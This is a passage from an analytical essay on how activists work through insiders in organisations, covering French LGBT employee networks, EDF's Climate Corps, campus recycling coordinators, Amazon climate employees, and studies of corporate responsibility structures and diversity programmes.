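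Recognition seems to have made it safer for the five French networks to complain. This is surprising because Githens observes that employers usually expect the groups they recognise to help the business, so these groups have to balance their activism against being useful. A recognised network also has more to lose, which should make it more cautious. Complaining may have been safer because the networks supplied services their employers had come to rely on, or because a company that had publicly praised its LGBT network would look bad if it punished the network for speaking up. Five networks are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and networks that became cautious or closed may have left fewer records in the archives.

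### Eight French organisations and four strategies

In *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change*, Buchter and Lobbedez (2025) study how eight organisations in the LGBT movement worked together inside and outside French employers. Some were made up of employees, and others were independent of any single employer. The groups shared a political agenda but took on different roles according to their position, their expertise and whether they preferred to persuade or disrupt. Buchter and Lobbedez call this a collaborative division of labour and trace it through four strategies.

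Groups amplified each other's work by drawing attention to it. NEOMA's *Insiders and outsiders* (2026), a summary from Lobbedez's business school, explains that the groups shared information, built on each other's initiatives and lent each other legitimacy. An employee network can look like a few people with a personal interest until a national organisation treats it as a serious partner. The national organisation also gains, because it can point to a network inside a large company to show that its demands come from people who work there.

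With the second strategy, groups compelled organisations to respond. Insiders acted as whistleblowers and checked whether their employer kept its commitments, while outsiders monitored employers and exposed those that did nothing. This strategy covers the last of the six steps described earlier, checking that a company does what it has approved.

Groups could also threaten an organisation's reputation. They publicly compared companies, praising some for good initiatives and criticising others for inaction. Praise is part of the threat because a company with a good ranking can lose it the following year.

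Buchter and Lobbedez call the fourth strategy "datactivism", which means producing and spreading data for a cause. Each group collected the information it could most easily get, such as benchmarks, case studies and evidence of discrimination. The data exposed gaps between promises and practice inside a company, and supported rankings, reports and warnings outside it. The other three strategies relied on this data.

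A hypothetical example shows why employees and outside organisations needed each other. Suppose the LGBT network at a bank surveys its members, which outsiders could not have done, and finds that only a third would report a homophobic remark. Managers could dismiss this as normal, and the network alone could not show that the bank was unusual. But an outside organisation has similar surveys from ten other employers, where the average is two thirds. It publishes the comparison, and the network takes it to the personnel department.

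Two groups sometimes did complementary parts of a job or both benefited, but support could also go only one way or be indirect. A researcher who counted only formal partnerships would therefore probably miss much of the cooperation.

In France, insiders sometimes threatened their employer's reputation, and outsiders sometimes tried to persuade companies by offering support and advice. This is surprising because earlier research mostly expected insiders, who depend on the company for their salaries, to negotiate and outsiders to apply pressure. NEOMA adds that groups changed their approach as the situation changed.

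Threats from insiders are especially credible because insiders know which of the company's claims are untrue. Some of the French groups could also speak as registered non-profits, so no single employee had to make the criticism. Outsiders can gain access by giving advice, and a company may take advice more readily from a group that also publishes rankings. Evidence from eight organisations in one movement can show that insiders sometimes threaten companies, but not how often they do so in general, so the usual pattern may still hold on average.

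Buchter and Lobbedez report that these groups achieved "intermediate outcomes", such as new channels of communication, responses from employers that might otherwise have stayed silent, a closer match between words and actions, and greater legitimacy for the activists and their methods. Most of these make later concessions more likely but are not concessions themselves. The closer match between words and actions comes nearest to a change in practice. The American research has a clearer measure of success, whether a company insures same-sex partners, but it gives less detail about the day-to-day cooperation that led to that result.

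### How much of the change did the activists cause?

Researchers have mostly studied LGBT campaigns that made progress. The Twin Cities alliance attracted attention because it was pioneering, and employees who gave up after one discouraging meeting are hard to find decades later. Githens cites earlier research on groups that failed because their employer was hostile or its support seemed insincere, and whose members became frustrated or angry. Companies can also refuse for a long time. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 97 of the Fortune 500 offered the benefit around 2000, and the Detroit carmakers had recently adopted it, but Exxon Mobil denied it to staff after the merger that created the company.

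These gaps weaken the American evidence less than the French, because Raeburn surveyed companies without networks and most of the Twin Cities groups did not win quickly. *Effects of Movements and Opportunities on the Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health Benefits* also provides some statistical support, linking LGBT employee groups to faster adoption in the Fortune 500.

A more serious limit is that the benefit cost companies little. *The Case for Retaining Domestic Partnership Laws and Policies* (2015), a brief from the LGBT advocacy organisation Human Rights Campaign (HRC), cites a 2005 survey of employers by the consultancy Hewitt Associates. For 64% of them, covering same-sex partners added less than 1% to the total cost of benefits, and only 5% reported an increase of 3% or more. HRC wanted cities to keep the benefit, so it had a reason to choose favourable figures, and the survey may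 have missed employers that never adopted the benefit because they expected high costs. But Roberts reported similar results in 1997, with increases of 1% or less at companies whose costs had risen.

The cost may have been low partly because employees had to tell their employer about a same-sex partner in order to insure them, and many did not feel safe doing so. Matt Coles of the American Civil Liberties Union said around 2000 that a civilian version of "don't ask, don't tell", the US military's rule that gay members had to hide their sexuality, was common at work.

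Under the simple model given earlier, conceding cost companies so little that even mild pressure might have been enough. We may therefore learn little from these results about demands that would cost a company much of its profits or force it to drop a product.

However, employers did not know at first how little they would pay. In 1997, a spokesperson for the Society for Human Resource Management, an association of personnel managers, told Roberts that cost was the main worry, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Activists could answer with figures from employers that had already made the change, as Fearing did. So insiders may have done a lot to lower the cost managers expected without changing the actual cost, which would have been harder to lower.

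The insurance bill was also the smaller part of what made the decision to offer domestic partner benefits difficult for an executive in 1993. *Taking Sides*, which examines adoption by the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2003, describes the benefits as socially stigmatised and highly controversial. Southern Baptists called a boycott of Disney when it announced a domestic partner plan, and some employers had moral objections. It therefore seems wrong to call this an easy win, though a boycott threat that fades is easier for a company to live with than a permanent loss of revenue.

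The last difficulty is that much else was changing at the same time. Githens attributes LGBT employees' progress over 25 years partly to shifts in individual attitudes and in society. Cities began offering domestic partner benefits before large companies did, starting with Berkeley, California, in 1984. During the economic boom of the late 1990s, employers who needed staff had a reason to offer these benefits even if no one had campaigned for them. By 2015, when the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide, 66% of the Fortune 500 offered domestic partner health benefits, and HRC had to argue that cities should keep theirs even though couples could now marry.

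These trends explain why more companies adopted the benefit over time, but they are worse at explaining why one company did so years before a similar one nearby. Employee pressure could well explain that difference, which fits Fearing's story of the employer who knew what competitors were doing and waited to be asked. The trends also depended partly on the activists. DeJordy believes that efforts like the one in the Twin Cities contributed to the wider change in how Americans treat LGBT people. If so, a study that controlled for public opinion would understate the activists' influence.

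## How have climate campaigners worked through people inside organisations?

The LGBT campaigns mostly began with employees who found each other and then looked for allies elsewhere. Environmental campaigners have sometimes started outside organisations, sending in their own people or pressing organisations to create jobs for the cause. Amazon employees who wanted faster action on climate change had no such jobs and campaigned publicly.

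### Graduate students placed by a campaign group

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) is an American environmental group that often cooperates with companies. Its Climate Corps programme, which started in 2008, places graduate students, called fellows, in companies, public agencies and other organisations for ten weeks to look for ways to save energy and cut emissions. According to EDF, more than 40% of Fortune 100 companies have taken part. The fellows are embedded activists, meaning people whom a campaign organisation places inside another organisation, with the host's consent, to push for reforms.

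EDF acts as a broker. It recruits host organisations, negotiates the scope of each project with them, and uses the fellow to bring in outside knowledge. Each fellow has access to an EDF adviser, technical tools, webinars, consultants and a large network of current and former fellows, so a student with no authority at the host can quickly find someone who has already solved the same problem at another company.

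*Advancing Reform* (Schifeling and Soderstrom, 2022) studied the 2016 programme, in which 126 fellows worked at 99 hosts, two-thirds of them companies. The researchers surveyed the fellows up to three times during the placement, interviewed fellows, alumni, EDF staff and a few supervisors, and compared each project's original plan with its final report. The final sample was 80 fellows, after the researchers excluded those with missing data and six who worked on overlapping projects.

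They measured success by the number of solutions a fellow added to the host's plan. One fellow did the carbon reporting in the plan and added nothing. Another, whose plan was about employee engagement, added ideas for lighting, heating, building layout and solar panels. On average, fellows added 2.6 solutions, and only 8% added none. But the average plan contained 2.9 ideas, of which the fellow completed 1.1 and dropped 1.8, so the final list was less than one idea longer than the original. The average of 2.6 is therefore better evidence that fellows could redirect a project than that they made it much bigger.

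Schifeling and Soderstrom used qualitative comparative analysis to find out what helped. This method sorts cases by their combination of conditions and looks for combinations that reliably occur with the outcome, whereas most statistical methods estimate how much each factor matters on average while holding the others constant. Qualitative comparative analysis allows for several combinations to lead to the same outcome, and for a condition to matter in one combination but not in another.

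In the version Schifeling and Soderstrom used, each fellow gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well a description fits. For "added many solutions", a fellow who added none scored about 0 and one who added four or more scored about 1. They scored six conditions the same way. Four covered whether the host was new to energy work, whether it was new to Climate Corps, how open-ended its plan was, and how small it was. The other two covered how intensively the fellow used EDF's resources and whether they asked EDF's network for advice at least as often as they asked people at the host.

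A combination is reliable if the fellows who fit it also tend to fit the outcome. If x is how well a fellow fits the combination and y is how well the same fellow fits the outcome, the standard measure is:

consistency = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of x

Suppose three fellows fit a combination at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 for adding many solutions. The smaller numbers in each pair add up to 1.6. Dividing that by the sum of the combination scores, 1.8, gives a consistency of about 0.89. Schifeling and Soderstrom required a consistency of at least 0.8 and applied some further checks. Six combinations passed, and 34 of the 80 fellows fitted at least one of them.

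These combinations reflect a tension between support and freedom to act. A host that has worked on energy for years can offer data, money and colleagues who understand the issue, but it has already decided how to define that issue. One fellow thought the city she worked for had chosen the wrong carbon goal. She suggested changing it, but wondered whether that was her place. A host that has done little work on energy leaves the fellow free to define the problem, but offers less of this support.

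Outside help mattered most at these two extremes. Henry (a pseudonym, like the other fellows' names) worked for a small public body that wanted him to do two specific tasks. He looked up the ten former fellows with the most similar projects, asked them what obstacles to expect, and combined what he learned with the public body's data. He then told his colleagues that they were concentrating on agencies with budgets of $200,000 a year, while one institution was spending $1 million a month on electricity. He added four solutions to a plan that had left him little room.

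Steven's host, a national health care provider, wanted a sustainability strategy, but Steven couldn't find the word "sustainability" on its website. He had lighting companies demonstrate their LED products and arranged a call between his manager and a respected industry figure who had already made similar changes. The manager became supportive after the call, and Steven added six solutions. Steven used outsiders mainly to convince his host that the ideas were feasible, whereas Henry used them to find new ideas for an existing programme.

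Fellows who added many solutions relied more on people at their host organisations than those who added few. Melanie worked at a manufacturer with 26,000 employees, where many people doubted that humans cause climate change. She asked someone there for advice at least once a day and learned to talk about stewardship and avoiding waste instead of climate.

The evidence is thinner for hosts with little prior work than for those with a lot. Only eight fellows fitted the one combination for the first group, compared with up to 22 for the second. Those eight worked at large hosts that were new to Climate Corps and, less consistently, had open-ended plans. The combination didn't require hosts to be new to energy work, so some may have done plenty of it before EDF arrived.

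The effect of outside help is also hard to separate from the effect of the person seeking it. Schifeling and Soderstrom found that fellows' use of the EDF network mostly reflected individual differences. An energetic fellow might contact more people and also come up with more ideas. The two researchers suggest experiments that randomly vary access to outside resources, which would help settle this.

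Fifteen months after the placements ended, EDF asked the hosts what they had done with the advice. Of the 68 that answered, 93% had used at least some of it. Another 31 did not answer, and if none of them had used any, the share would fall to about 64%, which would still be a good result. Both figures count a host that adopted one minor recommendation the same as one that adopted them all, and neither measures emissions. EDF also paid for part of the research. When hosts did not act, it was usually because they lacked money, disagreed internally or had lost the employee who championed the project.

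Every Climate Corps host had volunteered, which limits what campaigners can learn from the programme about companies that resist them. In the simple model given earlier, a fellow reduces the cost of conceding, and some energy projects pay for themselves, so EDF can get that kind of change without threatening anyone.

### Jobs that student activists helped create

A fellow who leaves after ten weeks depends on someone else to finish the work. Student environmentalists at American universities won something more lasting. In the late 1980s and early 1990s they pressed their universities to recycle, and many universities responded by making a member of staff responsible for it. (Students are unusual campaigners because they belong to the organisation without working for it.)

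Lounsbury (2001) found in *Institutional sources of practice variation* that universities staffed their recycling programmes in two ways. Some created a full-time post and hired an environmental activist to fill it, while others gave the work to an existing employee, who did it part-time and was more ambivalent about the environment. The choice depended partly on the Student Environmental Action Coalition, a national organisation that gave resources and support to student groups at particular universities. The coalition therefore influenced who ran recycling programmes, even though it had no say in hiring. However, it may have been most active where students were already well organised, and some of those universities might have hired an activist without its help.

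Of the 153 universities in Lounsbury's sample, 36 had a full-time recycling coordinator. Augustine, Hedberg and colleagues, in *Wasted?*, later looked for all 153 universities on an online forum where coordinators discussed their work. Coordinators from 33 of the 36 had joined, compared with those from 43 of the other 117, which had added recycling to an existing job. The full-time coordinators also posted about three times as often. This fits the idea that they cared more about the cause, but people who work on recycling all day also have more time to write about it and more questions to ask.

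The forum contains almost 32,000 messages from 1995 to 2020, which the coordinators wrote as events happened. They wanted to spread environmental values, but in the first year 88% of their conversations were mainly about practical problems such as bins, lorries and contracts. They talked to students about the environment, but advised each other to win over administrators by talking about savings. Many also tried to make recycling part of the existing waste department.

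This approach helped make recycling routine on American campuses, although the coordinators probably don't deserve all the credit, because towns and cities were also starting to recycle. The approach also limited the coordinators' careers. When universities began to appoint sustainability managers, around 2005 to 2010, coordinators had already been learning about green building and biofuels and wanted to do broader work. But administrators saw them as waste specialists, or "just a bunch of eco-janitors", as one coordinator complained, and mostly gave the new jobs to other people.

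Most of the recycling coordinators' jobs then disappeared. Andrew Hoffman, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that this could be a sign of progress, because the coordinators had made their own jobs unnecessary. That seems reasonable if the aim was for universities to recycle. But many coordinators had hoped to do more, and the movement lost experienced allies just as it turned to climate change.

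Their replacements did not necessarily come from outside the movement. Augustine and King (2024), in *From Movements to Managers*, analysed the careers of 800 people in campus sustainability. People with more experience in the environmental movement were more likely to become sustainability managers, but Augustine and King found that this advantage shrank as the job became established. A university creating its first such post may want someone who believes in the cause, whereas later it can hire people who have done the same job elsewhere. (Even those who hold the post can drift away from what the movement wanted, a process that Augustine has studied separately.)

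### Amazon employees with no office behind them

Staff set up Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) without a mandate from management. Amazon paid many of the group's early members partly in shares, which gave them a formal way to make a demand, because shareholders can propose resolutions for the company's annual meeting. Their resolution asked Amazon to publish a plan for dealing with climate change. More than 8,000 employees signed a letter supporting it, but shareholders voted it down in May 2019.

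That September, the group called a walkout for the 20th. It wanted Amazon to reach zero emissions by 2030 and to stop providing custom cloud services that help oil and gas companies extract more fuel. On the 19th, Amazon announced its Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040 by offsetting or removing whatever it still emitted. Employees walked out the next day as planned.

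The timing makes it likely that employees influenced the pledge, or at least the date of the announcement. But a company of Amazon's size would need more than a few weeks to prepare such a commitment, so the shareholder proposal and the letter, which came months earlier, may have mattered more than the walkout. Investors and customers were also asking large companies for climate targets. The pledge only partly met the group's demands, since the target was ten years later than the group wanted and Amazon kept its oil and gas customers.

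In April 2020 Amazon dismissed two of the group's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, saying they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Both had recently criticised the company's treatment of warehouse workers during the pandemic as well as its climate record, so it is hard to say how much the climate campaign contributed. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees' right to organise, concluded in 2021 that the dismissals were unlawful, and Amazon settled the case.

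By November 2025, the group was campaigning about the data centres Amazon was building for AI. In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, employees point out that Amazon's annual emissions have grown by roughly 35% since 2019, despite the pledge. More than 1,000 employees signed, far fewer than in 2019. The new letter also covers job losses, military technology and immigration enforcement, which may have put off people who would have signed a letter about climate alone. Amazon was also cutting thousands of office jobs, so signing probably felt riskier.

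In June 2026 some members took their case to Seattle's city council, which was considering a one-year ban on new large data centres. Five Amazon employees spoke at council meetings, and the council approved the ban unanimously on 9 June. The unanimous vote suggests that the ban would have passed without their testimony. Amazon's personnel department then called three of the speakers, all software engineers, to separate video meetings. The three filed a complaint with the city's civil rights office, accusing Amazon of breaking a Seattle ordinance by interrogating them about their testimony, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls* (2026).

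The two sides give different accounts of the meetings. According to a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, IT之家's *因批评AI数据中心迅速扩张，多名亚马逊工程师遭内部调查* (2026), the complaint alleges that Amazon told one engineer that the investigation could end in dismissal. A company spokesperson denied this and said Amazon was not planning to dismiss the engineers. The spokesperson said that employees may express personal opinions but need permission to speak for Amazon, and that the engineers might have appeared to be doing so. The distinction is real but awkward for insider activists, because naming their employer gives their testimony much of its credibility but may also make them seem to speak on the company's behalf.

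The group has not visibly slowed the construction. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly on data centres, according to *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning to Slow Its AI Data-Centre* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Local voters may be a larger obstacle. In November, Ohio voters approved 21 local measures to limit the size and electricity use of new data centres, and these measures affect three Amazon projects worth about $17 billion. Amazon has made some concessions to the towns where it builds, such as dropping non-disclosure agreements and promising money for local communities. The employees want more, including additional renewable energy near the data centres, more openness with staff about new projects, and worker-led oversight committees.

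### What a formal position changed

A formal position also gave people access to information. Henry could build his analysis because the host let him see its energy data, whereas AECJ members have no authority to ask how the company is carrying out its pledge. They can point out that emissions have risen, but they would struggle to find out which department fell short or to suggest an affordable remedy.

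AECJ had no formal position in the company, which made it easier to ask for things the company didn't want to discuss. A sustainability manager who proposed giving up Amazon's oil and gas customers would be asking colleagues in sales to lose revenue, and would probably soon need their cooperation on something else. AECJ had no such working relationship to protect. It also had to take its demands elsewhere, first to a shareholders' meeting and then to a city council, where management had less control over what employees could raise. This left its members more exposed to discipline, though the recycling coordinators found that a formal post didn't guarantee security either.

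These cases do not show that formal positions produce more concessions. Better lighting and recycling bins cost far less than giving up oil and gas contracts or slowing a $220 billion investment programme, so Amazon might have refused AECJ's larger demands even if a sustainability office had made them. Lounsbury's comparison is fairer because both groups of universities faced similar demands, but it concerns who ran the programmes, and a more committed coordinator does not necessarily recycle more waste.

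The worker-led committees that AECJ wants would give employees a formal position of their own. Their usefulness would depend partly on who decides what they may discuss. Climate Corps hosts wrote the original project plans, and universities defined the recycling coordinators' jobs. If Amazon similarly decided what the committees could discuss, they might be able to ask where a data centre gets its electricity but not whether the company should build the centre.

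## Do companies with such structures and insiders concede more?

Large companies that set up responsibility structures seem to yield to activists more readily than similar companies that don't. It is much less clear how much of this is due to insiders. The largest study counts structures but has no data on the people who use them, and studies with more evidence on insiders mostly measure outcomes other than concessions.

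### A score for how readily a company yields

*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009, chosen at random from those founded before 1990 that had been in the Fortune 500 at some point in that period. News archives showed 210 boycotts against these companies, and 47 of them (22.4%) ended in a concession.

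When a company doesn't concede to a boycott, news reports rarely make clear whether it fought back or ignored the campaign. So the researchers measured receptivity to activists with shareholder proposals on social issues, like the one Amazon's employees filed. A company can agree to such a proposal, in which case the sponsors withdraw it. Otherwise, it can let shareholders vote or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. The vote seldom forces a change. Almost all such votes are non-binding, and only four of 1,181 proposals at the 250 largest companies between 2006 and 2014 won a majority.

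The score for a given year uses the number of proposals the company accepted (P), the number it fought (N) and the total it received (V):

- if P is larger than N, receptivity = (P² − P × N) ÷ V²
- if P equals N, receptivity = 0
- if N is larger than P, receptivity = (P × N − N²) ÷ V²

Suppose a company received five proposals, accepted three, fought one and let shareholders vote on the fifth. Its score would be (9 − 3) ÷ 25 = 0.24. Accepting all five would score 1, and fighting all five would score −1.

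The average company received fewer than one proposal every two years. When a company received none, the researchers carried its last score forward. As a result, many scores depend on one or two old decisions, though the results were similar when the researchers left out the years without proposals. The score also counts every accepted proposal equally, whether the company agreed to publish a few figures or to stop selling a product.

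### Changes after a company adopts a structure

McDonnell and colleagues studied regular public reports on a company's social responsibility and board committees that oversee social or environmental policy. Companies often adopted these structures under pressure. Each additional boycott or shareholder proposal in a year was associated with about 16% higher odds that the company would start a report the next year and about 26% higher odds that it would create a committee.

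This makes a simple comparison misleading, because the companies with committees are disproportionately ones that activists had already been pressing. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a company that looked about equally likely to adopt the same structure that year but didn't. They measured how much each company's receptivity changed from the year before adoption to the year after, then subtracted the change at the matched companies from the change at the adopters. The table shows the results, adjusted for factors such as company size, financial performance and media attention.

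| Structure adopted | Matched pairs | Change at matched companies | Change at adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility report | 77 | −0.166 | +0.066 | 0.232 |
| Board committee | 44 | −0.126 | +0.135 | 0.261 |
| Either | 121 | −0.147 | +0.085 | 0.232 |

The difference of 0.232 is fairly large, about half a standard deviation of the receptivity score. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.38. The difference seems to last, since it was still 0.212 four years after adoption.

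However, well over half of the combined difference comes from the matched companies becoming less receptive, while the adopters changed only a little. So these structures may do more to keep a company from becoming less receptive to activists than to make it more receptive. That would still help campaigners, but those who expected a company to start conceding once it had a committee would probably be disappointed.

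Matching also can't remove differences that the researchers didn't measure. A new chief executive who wanted peace with activists might create a committee and accept more proposals, so the committee would appear to cause concessions that the chief executive had already wanted to make. McDonnell and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the adopters were simply becoming more responsible, and found no significant rise in their ratings from an independent agency. This supports their view that the structures mattered, but it also raises doubts about how much the concessions changed, since these companies settled with more activists without a significant improvement in their ratings. The concessions may have been small, or a year may have been too short for the ratings to reflect them.

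Conceding may also attract further demands. A follow-up paper, *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), argues that activists most often target companies that have been the most receptive or the most resistant. The 2015 data fit this argument. Resistant companies received an average of 1.46 proposals a year, receptive ones 0.63 and neutral ones 0.30. Managers therefore have some reason to doubt that a concession will end the pressure, although by this measure companies that resist face even more.

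### The missing employees

McDonnell and colleagues explain their result by saying that the structures empower monitors. A report gives outsiders information they can use against the company, and a committee makes particular directors answerable for the company's conduct. They suggest that employees can be monitors too, and cite Raeburn's finding that employee groups helped win domestic partner benefits.

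But the study's data don't measure what employees did, so a company with a committee and a determined employee network looks the same as one with a committee and no network. The higher receptivity could equally come from insiders who took demands to the committee, directors who feared blame, or campaigners who read the report and wrote better proposals. The study therefore supports the claim that structures make companies more receptive, but it doesn't show whether insiders contributed.

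### Employee groups and public support for LGBT rights

Statistical studies have linked employee groups to faster adoption of domestic partner benefits. For *Why Do Corporations Engage in LGBT Rights Activism?* (2020), Maks-Solomon and Drewry collected every public statement in support of LGBT rights by the 500 largest publicly traded American corporations from 2011 to 2017. Companies with LGBT employee groups were more likely to take a public position, but this held particularly for companies with highly educated workforces. Maks-Solomon and Drewry conclude that market, political and social forces don't fully explain why companies speak out, although employee groups cite all three, especially the market, when they make their case to managers.

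One explanation for the role of education is that skilled employees are expensive to replace, so managers listen to them. Another is that educated employees tend to hold more liberal views, so the employee group speaks for more of the workforce. In *When employees matter*, Selling and de Bakker (2025) provide some evidence for the second explanation. They studied which companies endorsed the Equality Act, a bill in the US Congress that would ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Companies with both an LGBTQ employee group and a liberal workforce were more likely to endorse it. Selling and de Bakker think the two reinforce each other, because the group makes the request and managers can judge from the general mood among staff what employees consider acceptable.

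This comes closer to testing the influence of insiders than counting committees does, because an employee group consists of people who chose to join. But liberal, educated employees are more likely to form a group, and they might also lead a company to speak out without one. A separate study used the Corporate Equality Index, in which HRC scores companies on their LGBTQ+ policies. According to Kuhnen's summary, companies scored higher if they had highly educated workers, operated in more liberal places or mainly served retail customers, and companies changed their policies in response to shareholder proposals on LGBTQ+ issues. So workforce, location and customers could all produce a pattern that looks like the influence of an employee group.

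(The index itself would be an awkward way to test the effect of structures. According to Smith School of Business' *What Drives Corporate LGBTQ+ Policies?*, one of its four criteria is internal education and accountability, so a company can gain points partly for its internal arrangements.)

These studies also can't show how much influence employee groups have over expensive decisions, because public statements and domestic partner benefits cost companies little.

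These findings may also be out of date, because the statements that Maks-Solomon and Drewry collected date from 2011 to 2017. *Diversity Ideologies and Employee Resource Groups* (2026) reports that activists opposed to diversity programmes, along with some of the media, have since singled out employee groups as potentially divisive. Some companies have renamed or rearranged their diversity work, and headlines often call this a retreat when it is only an update. An employee group that once helped LGBT campaigners may therefore now give their opponents a target. Managers may grant its requests more quietly or refuse them, and we can't tell which from the earlier data.

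### Putting someone in charge

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined which diversity programmes increased the share of women and Black people among managers. The study combined the annual workforce figures that 708 private workplaces sent to the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted seven kinds of programme. It compared each workplace with itself over time, so stable differences between employers, such as a long-standing commitment to diversity, couldn't explain the results.

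Three of the programmes made somebody responsible for progress: a diversity committee, full-time diversity staff, and an affirmative action plan. In an affirmative action plan, an employer sets goals for hiring and promotion and usually names an officer to pursue them. The other programmes were meant to reduce managers' bias or help women and minorities make contacts at work. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group.

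| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
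| Mentoring programme | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff clearly helped all three groups. The percentages make the changes sound bigger than they were, especially for Black managers, who were rare to begin with. At the average workplace that set up a committee, white women's share of managers rose from 23.0% to an estimated 26.2%, and Black women's from 1.4% to 1.8%.

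Some of the other programmes also worked better when someone was responsible for diversity. Mentoring had no clear effect on Black women's chances in workplaces without a responsible person, committee or plan, but raised their odds by about 35% in workplaces that had one. Kalev and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an organisation pursues a new goal seriously only when it appoints specialists to do so. A committee that meets every month keeps asking managers for the figures, whereas they can forget a training session when they are busy with production targets.

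The networking result suggests that not every structure helps. Networking programmes for women and minorities are the closest thing in the table to employee networks, and they were associated with a fall in Black men's odds. Kalev and colleagues point to earlier research in which white employees came to resent Black colleagues' organising. The fall was smaller where someone was also responsible for diversity, which suggests that networks do better when an office or committee supports them.

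The study is also rare in examining outside pressure and internal structures together. Companies with federal contracts face government checks on their hiring. Diversity training was associated with more white women and Black men in management at these companies, but with fewer women in management at companies without contracts. Full-time diversity staff made more difference at companies without contracts, where they raised Black women's odds of being in management by about 23% and Black men's by 27%, compared with 8% and 10% at contractors. A contractor usually has someone in charge of compliance already, so another specialist may add less. If so, outside pressure can partly replace insiders as well as strengthen them.

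Kalev and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at workplaces that eventually adopted a given programme, and the programmes worked no better at the first workplaces to adopt them. This makes it less plausible that committees only seem effective because committed employers create them, though an employer could still become more committed at the time it sets one up.

The results show that making someone responsible helps, but they don't show whether a tempered radical in the post would achieve more than a competent administrator. The government is also a more powerful outsider than most campaign groups, because it can cancel a contract.

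### Which department hears the demand

Campaigners can't always choose who receives their complaint. Delmas and Toffel (2008) argue in *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands* that a company's response depends partly on which department hears the complaint, because each department deals with different outsiders and passes on the concerns it understands. Lawyers hear from regulators, local communities and activists, while marketing staff hear from customers and know what competitors are doing.

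Delmas and Toffel sent a survey to 3,160 American industrial plants in heavily polluting sectors in late 2003. About 17% replied, and 493 gave complete answers. Environmental managers rated how much their company's legal and marketing departments had influenced the plant to improve its environmental performance, and did the same for outside groups such as customers, regulators and environmental organisations. They also used separate data, including how many people in each plant's state belonged to environmental groups, to estimate how much pressure the plant actually faced.

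Plant managers were more receptive to regulators, communities, activists and the media where the legal department had more influence, and to customers, suppliers and competitors where marketing had more influence. Plants whose managers listened to the market tended to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental problems, which 41% of the plants had adopted or were introducing. Plants whose managers listened to regulators and activists were more likely to join voluntary government programmes, which 24% of the plants had joined. They were less likely to adopt ISO 14001, perhaps partly because it requires audits that could uncover violations and create legal trouble.

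Two plants under the same pressure can respond differently because different staff interpret it. If an environmental group's letter goes to the lawyers, the response may be designed to satisfy the regulator. Adopting ISO 14001 doesn't guarantee less pollution, since the standard requires no level of environmental performance beyond a commitment to obey the law.

One weakness of the survey is that the same manager rated the departments and the outside groups, so a manager who readily gives credit would rate both highly and create a link between them. Delmas and Toffel checked whether a single tendency lay behind all the answers and found that it didn't, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their results could also arise without any insider activists, since a lawyer can pass on a campaigner's complaint purely because it might lead to a lawsuit.

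Weber, Rao and Thomas found something similar in *From Streets to Suites* (2009), which compared six German drug companies that faced a movement against genetic engineering in the 1980s. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011), German companies had been among the first to explore the technology commercially, and firms such as Hoechst and Boehringer Mannheim had set up their own laboratories and formed alliances with academic scientists.

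The protests weakened the managers who championed biotechnology inside the companies, divided senior executives and made investment look more uncertain. The effect of this uncertainty depended on how each company made decisions, and some of the six moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. In *How Social Protest Infiltrates the Realm of Commercial Decision Making*, a review of the study, Gilad (2012) emphasises that managers interpreted the protests in light of their own struggles over which projects to fund.

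This suggests that campaigners can benefit from insiders who don't share their aims. A manager who wanted the money for conventional drugs could cite the protests without objecting to genetic engineering. Such an ally might be more persuasive than an activist because colleagues would have no reason to suspect divided loyalties. But the manager might also be less reliable, and could be satisfied if the company moved the same research abroad, which would gain the campaigners little. With only six companies, it is hard to separate the effect of how they made decisions from the effects of their other differences.

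### What a direct test would have to measure

A direct test would need to record, for the same set of demands, whether outsiders were pressing, whether the company had a suitable structure, whether an insider took up the demand, and whether the company conceded. None of these studies records all four.

A study would also need to separate the combined effect of insiders and structures from the effect of each alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies concede to 20% of demands when they have neither, 25% with only an insider and 30% with only a structure. If the two effects added up, companies with both would concede to 35%. If they concede to 50% instead, the extra 15 percentage points are the amplification. A study that compared only companies with both to companies with neither would find a 30-point difference, but couldn't show how much of it came from insiders, structures or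 the combination.

Finding enough cases would be difficult. The 210 boycotts produced 47 concessions, an average of fewer than 12 for each of the four groups. Researchers would also need to record how much each demand would cost the company, since a structure that helps with cheap demands may not help with expensive ones. They would then need to follow each concession for several years to see whether the company carried it out.

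Public campaigns are also a biased sample. An effective insider may settle a demand before anyone calls a boycott, so the insider's best results would never appear in the news. To correct for this, researchers would have to collect demands, including failed ones, from campaigners' letters and company minutes.

Insiders probably choose demands that they expect to win, which would make them look more effective than they are, even in good records. A campaign organisation could avoid this problem with an experiment. If it had more requests for help than it could meet, it might choose at random which employee groups received its advice, model policies and contacts, then compare what the employers of the helped and unhelped groups did over the next few years. That would measure the effect of supporting insiders, which the organisation would most want to know.

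## When do these structures blunt a demand instead of carrying it?

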